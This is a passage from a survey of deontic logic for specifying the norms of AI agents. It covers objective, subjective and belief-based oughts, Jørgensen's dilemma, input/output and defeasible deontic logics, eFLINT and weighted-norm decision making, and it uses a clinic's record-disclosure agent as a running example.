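| 10 | 0 | 10 | Nikolai doesn't know that he ought not to bet |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Nikolai knows that he ought to win, but he can't knowingly win |

Suppose Nikolai can bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet, without knowing which side the coin shows. A correct bet pays 10 and a wrong one pays nothing. Under a rule that he ought to make the best choice given how the coin actually landed, he ought to bet on the side it shows when not betting pays 5. He therefore knows that he ought to bet, although he could lose everything. When not betting pays 10, it is obviously the sensible choice, but the rule doesn't require it because the correct bet pays just as much. When not betting pays nothing, he has a duty to win, but this doesn't help him choose a side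 because he doesn't know which bet is correct.

Horty solved the puzzles with action types, which Horty and Pacuit (2017) had added to the theory in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*. Betting heads when the coin shows heads and betting heads when it shows tails are different choices at different moments, but they belong to the same type. Horty compares types by their outcomes at every moment the agent might be at.

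### Objective and subjective oughts

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018) proposed doing without action types in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) supplied the axioms in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*. Nikolai knows which bet he is making but not which side of the coin is up, so he can't tell a winning heads bet from a losing one. The models already record which situations an agent can't tell apart, so the link between those situations can replace an action type.

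The objective "ought" is Horty's original one. For the subjective "ought", one choice dominates another if it does at least as well at every moment the agent might be at, whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. The agent subjectively ought to see to whatever all the undominated choices guarantee. This changes the verdicts on the puzzles:

- If not betting pays 5, no option dominates another, so Nikolai has no subjective duty to bet.
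- If not betting pays 10, it dominates both bets, so he ought not to bet, and he knows this.
- If not betting pays 0, both bets dominate it. He ought to bet, but he has no subjective duty to win.

Ramírez Abarca applies the same reasoning to Kolodny and MacFarlane's miners and concludes that the rescuers have no subjective duty to block a shaft. This avoids a terrible verdict, but it doesn't follow that they ought to block neither shaft, because blocking the right one would save one more miner. The logic has no probabilities with which to weigh that gain against the risk.

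In this logic, an agent that subjectively ought to do something can knowingly do it and knows that it has the duty. These laws assume that agents have corresponding options in situations they can't tell apart, and that they know nothing about the choices being made at the present moment beyond what their own choice guarantees. A clinic agent that could watch another agent's decision as it happened would violate the second assumption.

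Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove that their axioms are sound and complete, meaning that the provable formulas are exactly the valid ones. The completeness proof uses models with two value functions, one for each kind of "ought". They give a technical reason for using two functions and say they have no philosophical one. A single value function is enough for the subjective "ought" alone. Completeness for the combined logic with one value function is still an open problem in Ramírez Abarca's later thesis, as is finding axioms for Horty's logic with action types.

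### Oughts based on beliefs

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add probabilities and a "doxastic", or belief-based, ought. An agent doxastically ought to see to a result when every choice with the highest expected value guarantees it. In Rescue at even odds, the agent doxastically ought to refuse the pills.

Their main example concerns an anaesthetist. A patient needs surgery and has eaten an hour ago, but the chart wrongly implies that the patient has fasted. She gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies. The values are 1 if she gives it to a patient who has fasted, −1 if she gives it to one who has eaten, and 0 if she withholds it. The three kinds of "ought" then differ:

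- Objectively, she ought to withhold the anaesthetic, since the patient has eaten.
- Subjectively, she has no duty either way, since neither option dominates.
- Doxastically, she ought to give it if she thinks it more likely than not that the patient has fasted.

Her doxastic duty explains why one might excuse her, but it depends on rather strange values. A successful preparation for surgery counts as 1 and a death as only −1. If she is 90 per cent sure that the patient has fasted, giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of 0.8. If a death counts as −1,000 instead, the expected value falls to about −99, and she ought to withhold the anaesthetic. The designer therefore has to choose the numbers much more carefully than under the dominance rule.

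The doxastic "ought" can require an option even when another option subjectively dominates it. Suppose that giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it 1 if the patient has fasted, and that both are worth 0 otherwise, so giving it is never worse. The logic calculates each option's expected value from what the agent would believe given that she chose that option. If fasting is 10 per cent likely given that she gives the anaesthetic and 90 per cent likely given that she withholds it, the expected values are 0.2 and 0.9. She then ought to withhold it, because withholding it would be evidence that the patient has fasted. Those who think that only the effects of a choice should count would reject this verdict, so the logic relies on a disputed position in decision theory as well as on expected value.

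The axioms for this logic are sound and complete, and the logic is decidable, because any formula that isn't valid fails in some finite model. The completeness proof again needs a separate value function for each of the three kinds of "ought". A designer would normally want all three to share one standard of what counts as good and differ only in what the agent knows or believes, but the proof doesn't cover models with that restriction.

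## Whether "ought" sentences can be true or false

Every logic discussed so far, from SDL to the stit systems, has conditions under which an "ought" sentence is true. But norms resemble commands, and a command like "Don't disclose the record!" is neither true nor false. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out in the late 1930s that this creates a puzzle, now called Jørgensen's dilemma. By the usual definition, an inference is valid if its conclusion can't be false when its premises are true, so commands can't take part in inferences at all. Yet some inferences with commands seem as good as any others. *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions* (Hilpinen 2006) quotes an example of Jørgensen's, in which the commands to love your neighbour as yourself and to love yourself lead to the command to love your neighbour.

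In *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, Hansen explains why commands lack truth values by asking what is at fault when a sentence and the facts don't match. If an agent discloses a record, a log entry that the agent kept the record private is false. If somebody had commanded the agent to keep the record private, the disclosure is wrong, but the command isn't false.

### "Ought" inside longer sentences

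The dilemma matters mainly when a norm is part of a longer sentence. If every norm stood alone, a program could store a list of commands and check the agent's conduct against each. But norms can also appear inside conditionals. For example, the clinic might have the rule "If the agent ought to keep a record private, it logs every request for that record", which has the form Op → q. The truth value of a material conditional depends on the truth values of its two parts, and Op may have no truth value.

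The disputed laws of deontic logic contain "ought" sentences in the same way. Axiom D, Op → ¬O¬p, has one on each side of an arrow, and agglomeration joins two with "and". Even "not" causes problems. In the chapter *Deontic Logic: Categorical Norms* of the 1963 book *Norm and Action*, von Wright finds three possible meanings for "You ought not to open the window":

- a prohibition on opening the window
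- a permission to leave it closed
- a report that nobody has ordered you to open it

Only a report about a norm can be true or false, not the norm. Von Wright therefore applied "not", "and" and "or" only to reports about norms, although he thought that the laws of deontic logic ultimately concern the norms themselves.

In 1939 Albert Hofstadter and J. C. C. McKinsey proposed replacing truth with satisfaction, where a command is satisfied if what it demands is the case. Walter Dubislav had already suggested a similar method, in which one describes the world as it would be if people obeyed a command, draws conclusions from that description, and turns these back into commands. By this method, "Thou shalt not kill" yields "Cain shall not kill Abel".

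Adding facts as premises makes the results odd. In one of Hansen's examples, the Sheriff of Nottingham commands his men to hang everyone who lives in the forest, but nobody hangs any member of Robin's band. The command and this fact would together imply that no forest dweller is to be a member of the band, although the Sheriff wasn't making rules about membership.

Satisfaction doesn't help with the clinic's logging rule either. The command to keep a record private is satisfied if the record stays private. Substituting this for Op turns the rule into "If the record stays private, the agent logs every request for it". An agent that leaked the record would then have no duty to log requests, even though it ought to have kept the record private.

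### Cognitivism

Cognitivists avoid the dilemma by denying that moral norms are like commands. They hold that "John ought not to pour boiling water over Katie" is true or false in the same way as other sentences. Innala points out that mainstream deontic logic presupposes this view. Grammar gives the view some support, since people use "ought" sentences after "if", "it is true that" and "she doubts that" as freely as any others. Someone who rejects cognitivism has to explain these uses without assuming that "ought" sentences can be true or false.

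The legal philosopher Georges Kalinowski also appealed to ordinary speech. People say it is true that one must respect another person's right to live, and they would say so whatever legislators had enacted. Hansen replies that this confuses the truth of a norm with its validity, meaning its recognition in a certain society. His reply seems right about parking rules but less convincing about the right to life, because people also say that whole societies have been mistaken about that right.

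The best-worlds rule makes "ought" sentences true or false relative to a ranking of worlds, so a cognitivist still has to say which ranking is correct. Innala favours a semantics like Feldman's, which ranks worlds by intrinsic value, and thinks that such an analysis reveals what moral "ought" sentences have always meant. This claim fails Charlow's test of neutrality, since Kantians who reject Feldman's theory still know what "ought" means. A designer can instead leave the ranking open, but the logic then provides only truth relative to a ranking, which people who deny that there are moral truths can also accept.

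### Reports about a code

The descriptive reading, which Bengt Hansson and von Wright both used, applies the logic to statements about norms. Suppose somebody asks about parking and you reply, "You may park your car in front of my house." In *Norms Language and Truth*, another chapter of *Norm and Action*, von Wright distinguishes two uses of such a reply. If you are giving permission, your words are neither true nor false. If you are telling the person about the local parking regulations, your words are true if a regulation permits parking there. On the descriptive reading, "If the agent ought to keep a record private, it logs every request" causes no difficulty, because its first half is a statement about what the clinic's code requires.

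Innala objected to this reading because a code may require staff to lock the cabinet and set the alarm without containing a separate norm to lock the cabinet. Inheritance and the other familiar laws then lose their support. A code can even be inconsistent without its authors noticing. For example, one clinic rule might require staff to store records only in a form that nobody can read without a key, and another might make encryption optional. According to Innala, von Wright came to accept that the laws need further assumptions about the rationality of the people who make the norms.

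The natural reply is to stipulate that a code includes everything that follows from its written rules. Hilpinen mentions such codes, which logicians call deductively closed. One way to define closure is to let Op mean that nobody can comply with the whole code unless p is true. Inheritance then holds, because anyone who must lock the cabinet and set the alarm in order to comply must lock the cabinet. Agglomeration holds for a similar reason. The clinic could also use a program to find that its storage rule requires encryption, even though another rule makes encryption optional.

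Even people who reject inheritance for the moral "ought" can accept it on this reading. An actualist denies that someone who would misbehave at a wedding ought to accept the invitation. But the actualist can agree that if a code requires that person to accept and behave, they can't comply without accepting.

The stipulation has limits when norms conflict. Hilpinen reports Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin's argument that axiom D fails for statements about a code, because a legislator can issue two incompatible norms. If the clinic's code requires a doctor both to warn a patient's partner and not to warn the partner, nobody can comply with the whole code. The closed code therefore requires everything, including the sale of the record, as in SDL without axiom D.

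A designer can prevent this by defining closure differently, for instance with Horty's sets of norms that the agent could obey together. Conditional norms also need care, because treating them as material conditionals brings back Chisholm's puzzle. So the stipulation answers Innala's objection, but the laws then depend on how the designer closes the code, a choice that the people who wrote the norms may never have agreed to. Norm-based logics such as input/output logic, which Pigozzi and van der Torre treat as a response to Jørgensen's dilemma, offer several ways of closing the code.

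### Norms that become true when somebody issues them

Hilpinen's own solution is that a norm and a report of it have the same content. When the clinic's director signs the sentence "The agent ought not to disclose records", the signature makes the sentence true within the clinic's system of norms. A receptionist without the authority to make rules couldn't make it true by putting it on a notice. When an auditor later writes the same sentence in a report, it is true because the director signed it. Since the director and the auditor express the same proposition, the same logic covers both norms and reports.

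Hansen's objection to similar proposals is that if every command is true when somebody means it seriously, then any seriously meant command follows from any other. This seems mistaken, because a sentence follows from another only if it is true in every possible case in which the other is true, and the director could have signed one rule without signing the other.

The account works well for laws and workplace rules but is hard to extend to morality, because no person made cruelty wrong by enacting a rule against it. Von Wright observed that moral principles can hardly count as prescriptions unless one takes morality to come from God, and he did not discuss whether they can be true or false.

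### Acceptance instead of truth

Expressivists hold that moral sentences express practical attitudes, such as plans or preferences, rather than beliefs about moral facts. In *Decision Theory*, Charlow uses Newcomb's problem to support a version of this view. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may open both boxes or only B. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in B if it predicted that you would open only B, and left B empty otherwise.

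Evidential and causal decision theorists both understand the word "ought", but they disagree about which boxes you ought to open. Evidential decision theorists say you ought to open only B, because people who open only B almost always find the million. Causal decision theorists say you ought to open both, because your choice can't change what is already in B, and opening A gains you $1,000 whatever B contains.

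If the causal theory were part of the meaning of "ought", the sentence "You ought to open only box B" would be false in every possible situation, and it would be hard to explain why a competent speaker would assert it. To avoid this, Carr makes the decision rule a parameter, so that the sentence is true relative to the evidential theory and false relative to the causal one. Charlow finds this promising but objects that it seems to imply that evidential theorists speak truly when they use the sentence, even if the causal theory is correct and their advice is therefore false.

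Charlow's solution keeps the parameter but replaces truth conditions with a description of what it takes for a competent speaker to accept an "ought" sentence. People who accept the evidential theory will accept "You ought to open only box B", and people who accept the causal theory will reject it. Which of them is right is a question about how to make decisions, and the meaning of "ought" doesn't settle it.

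Acceptance can also replace truth in explaining conditionals. On an account that Charlow discusses, a person accepts "if p, then q" when adding p to their views would lead them to accept q. We can similarly call an inference valid if anyone who adds its premises to their views thereby accepts its conclusion. Neither definition requires p to be true or false, so p could be "the agent ought to keep the record private". But we still need to explain what it means to add an "ought" to one's views. Adding a fact rules out the worlds where it is false, whereas adding an "ought" may mean changing one's ranking or decision rule.

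A program could use this approach by storing each party's values and decision rule and working out which "ought" sentences that party accepts, but it couldn't determine which party is right.

### Truth conditions without moral facts

Expressivists can still call moral claims true. On Paul Horwich's minimalist view, the concept of truth is just the principle that the proposition that p is true if and only if p. Saying it is true that the doctor ought to warn the partner is then the same as saying that the doctor ought to. *A Minimalist Solution to Jørgensen's Dilemma* (Volpe 1999) bases a response to the dilemma on this view. However, truth in this thin sense may not explain much about what "ought" sentences mean.

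Chrisman argues in *Metanormative Theory and the Meaning of Deontic Modals* that "ought" sentences can have informative truth conditions without describing reality. The argument depends on distinguishing a semantic rule, which specifies when a sentence is true given the meanings of its parts, from a metasemantic account, which explains why the sentence has that content.

Chrisman's semantic rule refines the best-worlds rule in response to Peter Geach's point that "John ought to hit Tom" doesn't seem equivalent to "Tom ought to be hit by John", although John hits Tom in the same worlds in which Tom is hit by John. Chrisman therefore lets "ought" apply to prescriptions, which are legitimate or illegitimate relative to a norm, as well as to propositions. An "ought" sentence is true when what follows "ought" is correct relative to every world-norm pair in a set that the context supplies. At the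 clinic, the prescription "notify the patient", addressed to the agent, might be legitimate when "get the agent to notify you", addressed to the patient, isn't.

Representationalists explain a sentence's content by what the sentence represents, and inferentialists by its role in reasoning. Chrisman argues that both can accept the semantic rule without treating "ought" claims as descriptions of how things actually are. If that is right, a designer who uses such a rule isn't committed to the existence of moral facts.

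The designer is still committed to the laws that the rule validates. Chrisman acknowledges that the standard semantics seems to rule out some moral dilemmas "by semantic fiat", but thinks a broadly similar semantics can deal with this. Until someone modifies the rule, the case of the doctor with two duties remains an objection to it, whether or not there are moral facts.

### What a specification can state truly

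The clinic can write a specification without choosing between these views by labeling each O with the relevant code. O₁ stands for what the clinic's code requires and O₂ for what data-protection law requires, with an agreed definition of closure for both. O₁¬d means that the clinic's code requires the agent not to disclose the record. Cognitivists and expressivists can check this against the same rule book and get the same answer. O₁p and O₂¬p can both be true, so a program can report a conflict between the two codes without contradiction.

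Innala doubts that any deontic logic could be neutral between cognitivism and its rivals. (This issue is separate from weak and strong non-neutrality, which concern a logic's models and inferences.) The labelled notation is neutral between cognitivism and its rivals, but only because it describes what codes require instead of what people really ought to do. Innala wants a logic of the latter, and argues that actual codes have very little to do with it, since a code may only represent the will of a dictator.

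For the same reason, a proof that the clinic's code forbids disclosure doesn't show that disclosure is wrong. That conclusion requires a further moral premise, such as that the agent ought to do whatever the code requires. No proof about the contents of the code can establish such a premise. In *A Linguistic Turn in the Philosophy of Normativity?*, Broome distinguishes rules from reasons, and cites the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition as one that people have no reason to follow.

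What a code requires can differ from what most people think an agent ought to do. Suppose a clinic's code forbids disclosure without the patient's consent, because whoever wrote it forgot about emergencies. An unconscious patient arrives at another hospital, and the doctors there ask the clinic's AI agent about allergies. A program can correctly prove that the code forbids the agent to answer, but most people would think that the agent ought to answer. Likewise, the proofs that Bringsjord and colleagues want from robots establish only that an action is permissible under the code that the overseers chose. If that code doesn't mention an action, a proof that nothing in it forbids the action is no evidence that the action is right.

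A doctor at the clinic can think that the agent ought to answer without misreading the code. If the doctor enters a norm for emergencies under a separate label, a program can output two true statements, that the doctor's norms require an answer and that the clinic's code forbids one. Because these statements only report the norms, somebody at the clinic still has to decide which norms the agent will follow, and that decision is a command.

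## Deriving obligations from a list of norms

Norm-based logics keep the clinic's policy as a list of norms and calculate from it what the agent ought to do in a given situation. Nobody has to rank possible worlds first, and the norms don't have to be true or false, which avoids Jørgensen's dilemma. The best-known example is input/output logic. Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, write each norm as a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the norm requires under that condition. With t for a tautology, d for disclosure and n for notice, the clinic's policy becomes three pairs:

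- (t, ¬d)
- (d, n)
- (¬d, ¬n)

A program first takes the known facts and adds everything that follows from them. It then collects the requirements of all norms whose conditions are among the results. It outputs those requirements, and everything that follows from them, as the list of obligations in that situation. Makinson and van der Torre compare logic to a secretary, who prepares the information and unpacks the results but doesn't write the norms.

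The same output comes from three rules:

- Strengthening the input: from (a, x), infer (b, x) if b implies a.
- Conjoining output: from (a, x) and (a, y), infer (a, x ∧ y).
- Weakening output: from (a, x), infer (a, y) if x implies y.

The last two are agglomeration and inheritance for conditional norms. The axiom O(p/p) has no counterpart, because input facts don't automatically become obligations. For example, an agent that discloses a record doesn't acquire a duty to disclose it by doing so.

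Makinson and van der Torre also consider two optional rules:

- Disjoining input: from (a, x) and (b, x), infer (a ∨ b, x).
- Cumulative transitivity: from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), infer (a, y).

With cumulative transitivity, the agent assumes it will meet one obligation when working out the next. If no facts are known, the basic rules yield only the ban on disclosure. Adding cumulative transitivity also yields the duty not to notify.

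The rule of disjoining input allows reasoning by cases, which causes the same problem here as it did for the rescuer with the two pills. If the norms require the rescuer to refuse both pills, but to take the matching one given either gene, the rule yields a duty to take a pill as well as the duty to refuse. Without the rule, the rescuer's only duty is to refuse both pills until they learn which gene they have. So a designer can make a cautious code inconsistent by adding a seemingly harmless rule of logic.

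### When a norm is already broken

Suppose the clinic's agent has disclosed the record. The basic rules yield the duty to notify, but also a duty not to have disclosed, which is no help now. Cumulative transitivity makes things much worse:

1. Strengthening the input turns (t, ¬d) into (d, ¬d).
2. It also turns (¬d, ¬n) into (d ∧ ¬d, ¬n), since a contradiction implies everything.
3. Cumulative transitivity combines these into (d, ¬n).
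4. Together with (d, n), this gives (d, n ∧ ¬n), from which every other obligation follows.

*Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001) remedies this by using only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Given a disclosure, any set that includes the ban has ¬d in its output, so the ban must be left out. The other two norms remain and yield the duty to notify. The clinic's list itself doesn't change, so an auditor can run it again without the disclosure as input, derive the ban and record the breach.

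One could instead drop the rule for strengthening the input, but then a norm about disclosures might not cover disclosures on a Tuesday. Makinson and van der Torre call dropping the rule "very heavy-handed". *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic* replaces the rule with a weaker one.

Makinson and van der Torre are unsure whether the output should always have to be consistent with the facts. Suppose it is eleven o'clock and the agent is going to disclose a record at noon. If the program treats the disclosure as a fact, it removes the ban on disclosure, even though the agent could still obey that ban. They suggest that when a fact can still be changed, perhaps the program should remove nothing as long as the output is consistent in itself. Under the basic rules, the agent would then have a duty to notify the patient at eleven and not to disclose the record at noon. That matches the policy, but an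 agent that did both would notify the patient of a disclosure that never happened.

Another doubt is that the result can depend on how the norms are worded. Makinson and van der Torre adapt an example from Prakken and Sergot about a cottage that must have neither a fence nor a dog, but must have a fence and a warning sign if it has a dog. Suppose it has a dog. If the ban is a single norm, the program removes all of it, and the cottage must have a fence and a sign. If the ban is two norms, one against fences and one against dogs, the program can keep the ban on fences. That ban conflicts with the duty to have a fence, so there are two largest sets of norms instead of one.

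Writing norms in small pieces helps an agent find its duties when two codes conflict only in part. In the cottage example, splitting the ban on dogs and fences creates a conflict that the people who wrote the rules presumably didn't intend. But keeping the ban as a single norm can remove too much. If there were no norm about what to do with a dog, getting a dog would also cancel the ban on fences. Makinson and van der Torre consider splitting all norms automatically, but say this "looks suspiciously like hacking".

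Someone also has to decide what the agent does when there are several largest sets. If the agent accepts whatever at least one set implies, the cottage must have a fence and must not have one. If it accepts only what both sets imply, the cottage needs neither a fence nor a sign, but any fence must come with a sign. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* provides a proof system for the first policy, which logicians call credulous. A third policy is to choose one set, for which the designer needs priorities.

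### Priorities between rules

Defeasible deontic logic builds priorities in. Its conclusions are defeasible, meaning that new facts can overturn them. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, describe a theory as a set of facts, a set of rules and a superiority relation, which specifies the stronger of two rules. They give an example with two rules:

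- A vehicle ought not to enter the park.
- In an emergency, a vehicle ought to enter the park.

To prove an obligation, one needs a rule for it whose condition holds. Every rule for the opposite whose condition also holds must lose to a stronger rule. Without an emergency, only the first rule applies, so the vehicle ought to stay out. In an emergency both apply, and the result depends on the superiority relation:

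| Stronger rule | Result in an emergency |
|---|---|
| The emergency rule | The vehicle ought to enter |
| The general ban | The vehicle ought to stay out |
| Neither | No obligation either way |

The clinic's ban on disclosure and its exception for court orders work in the same way. The rules apply only from conditions to conclusions, so they don't imply that there ought not to be a court order. The designer doesn't have to say that court orders are abnormal, which Parent's logic with two rankings requires. But the designer must say which rule is stronger, and can decide this for any reason, such as the authority behind the rule or its moral importance.

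Priorities don't always settle what to do. Hansen, in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, reports that it has been difficult to find a formal way of resolving conflicts with them. Suppose the clinic's agent has three rules, from weakest to strongest:

- Reception tells it to email a patient a reminder.
- The clinic forbids it to keep copies of emails to patients.
- The law requires anyone who emails a patient to keep a copy.

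| What the agent does | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|
| Sends the email and keeps no copy | The law |
| Sends the email and keeps a copy | The clinic's ban |
| Sends no email and keeps no copy | Reception's instruction |

The last option isn't recommended under defeasible deontic logic, although most people would probably choose it because it breaks only the weakest rule. If the condition of the legal rule is "the agent emails a patient", the agent at first has duties to send the email and keep no copy, and acquires a duty to keep a copy only after sending it. If the condition is "the agent ought to email a patient", with the same priorities, the duty to keep a copy applies from the start and overrides the clinic's ban.

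Conditions of the second kind also allow rules such as "If the agent ought to keep a record private, it ought to log every request for that record". Basic input/output logic can't express such rules because its conditions contain no obligations.

Governatori and colleagues also have a compact notation for contrary-to-duty obligations. The rule "do not disclose ⊗ notify" means that the agent ought not to disclose, and that if it does, it ought to notify. An agent that discloses a patient's record and then notifies the patient has complied with this rule, though to a lower degree than if it had kept the record private. If the two duties are written as separate rules, the agent has broken the first. The designer therefore has to decide whether fulfilling the second duty compensates for breaking the first. It does in a contract under which customers pay within seven days or else pay interest,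 so the ⊗ rule suits that case. Separate rules may suit the medical record better, because the patient may not think that a letter makes up for the disclosure.

Even a clear priority between norms leaves room for interpretation. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) applied defeasible deontic logic to a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid. The centre cell is off-limits, but a green sign permits the cube to enter it, and this permission outranks the ban. The ban could apply to the cube's centre or its whole footprint, and at intervals or at every point along its path. All these readings fit the rule, but the robot's compliance rate varied drastically between them.

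### Norms, actions and facts

Other logicians trace the problem to using one kind of formula for everything. Goranko, in *How deontic logic ought to be*, argues that ordinary reasoning about norms combines several kinds of expression with different logical properties. In one of his examples, everyone over 20 may buy alcohol from liquor stores, Pippi is 21, and she is buying beer from a liquor store. It follows that the purchase is legal. The premises are a norm, a fact and a report of an action, and the conclusion is a statement about compliance.

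Goranko's language, MS-Deon, has separate sorts of expression for norms, actions and propositions. "Ought", "may" and "must not" apply to actions. Reports about norms, such as "this norm is in force" and "this agent complies with it", are propositions. Rules connect the sorts. For example, if an agent may do something and does it, its doing so is legal.

Some of these rules involve moral choices. Suppose the clinic's agent must not cause a leak. One of Goranko's rules then forbids any action that is certain to cause a leak. Goranko mentions a stronger version that forbids any action that could cause one. Under that version the agent could hardly send an email, so choosing between the two means taking a position on risk.

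The models also exclude some conflicts. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, and nothing is both permitted and forbidden, so a doctor can't be both obliged and forbidden to warn a patient's partner. Goranko leaves the questions of how to resolve conflicts and how norms extend to composite actions for other work.

A similar separation is already in use in eFLINT, a programming language for norms. van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, discuss 11 software systems that use it, one of which is an operational service. Their running example is an auction:

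- Placing a bid is an institutional action, one that exists only because of the rules. The item must be on display, and the bid must be higher than all earlier bids.
- Raising a hand is a physical action that counts as placing a bid.
- When the auctioneer ends the bidding, the highest bidder acquires a duty to pay. The duty has a holder, a claimant and a condition under which it is violated.

If someone performs a prohibited action, eFLINT reports a violation but still carries out the action's effects. This lets a program track what happens after a breach, including any new duties. eFLINT is meant for software experts, and lawyers would use a simpler language on top of it.

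### What no norm mentions

A list of norms never covers every action, so the designer has to decide what the agent may do in the cases it leaves out. The simplest policy is that whatever isn't forbidden is permitted, which logicians call weak or negative permission. Oddly, if neither rule in the park example is stronger, entering and staying out are both weakly permitted, because there is no obligation either way. Likewise, if the clinic has a ban on disclosure and a conflicting duty to disclose, but forgets to rank them, disclosure is weakly permitted, and an agent that may do anything weakly permitted would take the clinic's oversight as permission to disclose.

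The alternative is to require an explicit, or strong, permission. It is less clear what follows from one. Makinson and van der Torre distinguish two answers:

- Forward permission treats one explicit permission as if it were an obligation, adds it to the real obligations, and permits whatever follows. Permissions can't be combined with each other. A nurse who may take Monday off and may take Tuesday off can't infer that taking both days off is allowed.
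- Backward permission protects actions from new prohibitions. If the agent may disclose records to a patient's doctor, the clinic can't add a ban on all disclosure without forbidding something it has expressly permitted.

The first is useful to someone who wants to know what they may do, and the second to someone who is changing the rules.

eFLINT permits an institutional action only if its conditions are met, but it permits a physical action unless that action counts as a prohibited institutional action. Suppose "disclose a record" is institutional and "print a file" is physical. If the designer forgets to write that printing a record for a visitor counts as disclosing it, eFLINT permits the agent to print it. By default, eFLINT also treats a fact as false if nothing establishes it, so a patient's unrecorded refusal counts as no refusal. The designer can instead declare a type of fact "open",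 and the program reports an error when it needs a fact of that type and doesn't have it.

MS-Deon doesn't require a choice here, because its models allow an action to be neither permitted nor forbidden. A machine still has to decide whether to take such an action.

### Choosing the least severe violation

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, October 2026) proposes a much simpler language combined with a method for making decisions. Its obligations and prohibitions apply only to single items such as "the agent notifies the patient", not to combinations with "and" or "or". This restriction comes partly from Mīmāṃsā, a school of Sanskrit philosophy in which each command has a single goal. Alf Ross's inference from "post the letter" to "post it or burn it" can't arise, because the conclusion can't be written in this language.

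The restriction rules out writing that the agent ought to encrypt or delete a record, so the agent can't combine that norm with a ban on deletion to conclude that it ought to encrypt. But conditions may contain obligations and prohibitions, so a designer who foresees the problem can write "if deletion is forbidden, the agent ought to encrypt".

Factual detachment fails under the best-worlds rule but is an axiom here, so an agent that has disclosed a record ought to notify the patient. An action can be both obligatory and forbidden without making anything else obligatory, so the doctor who believes in two duties can state both.

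Norms can also be "doxastic", meaning that they depend on beliefs. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, an autonomous car ought to move right if an emergency vehicle approaches from behind, but there may be a cyclist on its right. "Don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist" is a more cautious norm than "don't move right if you believe there is a cyclist". A clinic could similarly forbid disclosure when its agent can't rule out that the caller is an impostor.

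To choose between actions, the agent adds up the weights of the norms that each action would break, and takes the action with the lowest total. Suppose failing to make way has a weight of 1, and moving right when there is a cyclist has a weight of 2:

| | Cyclist | No cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 |

If the car doesn't know whether there is a cyclist, it compares the worst case of moving, which is 2, with the worst case of staying still, which is 1, and doesn't move. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averages because the possibilities may not be equally likely. But under their worst-case rule, the car would block an ambulance even if the chance of a cyclist were one in a million. If it had probabilities and minimised the expected weight, it would move whenever that chance was below one half. Engesser and Ciabattoni's method therefore builds in the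 worst-case rule that Carr wanted to keep separate from the meaning of "ought".

They prove that if the norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs, and those beliefs are true, then a decision that is best given the agent's beliefs is also best given the facts. In the revised example, the car ought to move right only if it can rule out a cyclist. If it can't, staying put breaks no norm, even when there is no cyclist and the ambulance has to wait. Judging by beliefs and judging by facts give the same result here because the designer has written the caution into the norm.

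Adding up the weights of norms is a moral choice too. Suppose the ban on disclosing a record has a weight of 10 and each of eleven logging duties has a weight of 1. If the agent can meet all the logging duties only by disclosing the record, it will disclose it, because the duties' total weight of 11 exceeds the ban's 10. A designer can prevent this by giving the ban more weight than all the lesser norms together, but has to check that weight again whenever someone adds a norm.

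One could also rule out violations entirely instead of weighing them against other goals. Waldner and colleagues tried both approaches with their robot arm, using the same rules for each. One planner discards any move that it predicts will break the law. Another penalizes each violation, so it crosses the forbidden cell if this brings the cube more than half a cell's width closer to its goal per violation.

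### When a list becomes a ranking

A list of norms can itself produce a ranking of worlds. In *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, van Benthem, Grossi and Liu study how a priority order on properties, which they compare to a law, corresponds to a betterness order on states. *Priority Structures in Deontic Logic* combines such priority lists with Hansson's conditional obligations. One simple method compares two worlds by the most important norm that only one of them satisfies.

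Suppose the clinic puts its ban on disclosure first, the duty to notify after a disclosure second, and the ban on false notices third. The clean world then ranks first, followed by the false alarm, the reported breach and the secret breach. If the clinic moves the ban on false notices to the top, the false alarm ranks last. The clinic's policy left the false alarm's rank open, so whoever sets the priorities also decides which unwritten norm about disclosure, given a notice, holds.

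Engesser and Ciabattoni's weights also produce a ranking. A reported breach ranks above a secret one whatever the weights, because the secret breach breaks an additional norm. But the ranking is complete, because any two totals can be compared. Someone who thinks two duties are incomparable can state both in the logic, but still has to give them weights before the agent can choose.

The correspondence is less straightforward for norms that depend on beliefs. An action that breaks no norm today may break one tomorrow because the agent has learned something, so the ranking has to include the agent's beliefs in each world or change as the agent learns. The two approaches also differ in the reminder email case. Ranking the three outcomes by the most important rule on which they differ puts sending no email first, whereas defeasible deontic logic requires the agent to send the reminder.

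Constraints are easier to write as a list of norms than as a ranking of outcomes. If the clinic wants agent A not to leak one record even when the leak would prevent agent B from leaking five, it can give A the norm "A does not leak" and no norm about B's leaks. Nobody then has to explain how a world with five leaks can rank above a world with one. Utilitarianism is easier to write as a ranking, because an agent given only the norm "maximise well-being" would still need a comparison of outcomes to derive any particular action.

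Both a list of norms and a ranking have difficulty with unforeseen cases, such as when a patient is unconscious and another hospital needs to know their allergies. A list that requires confidentiality without an exception for emergencies gives the wrong answer. A ranking could give a better one, but only if somebody has already compared a breach of confidence with a risk to the patient's life.

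## Encoding norms in theorem provers and logic programs

People can check three norms by hand, but not a whole data-protection law. Benzmüller and colleagues therefore developed LogiKEy, a method for running deontic logics on existing theorem provers. Its host language is classical higher-order logic (HOL), and a designer builds three layers on top of it:

- Layer 1 is a deontic logic, or a combination of logics, defined in HOL.
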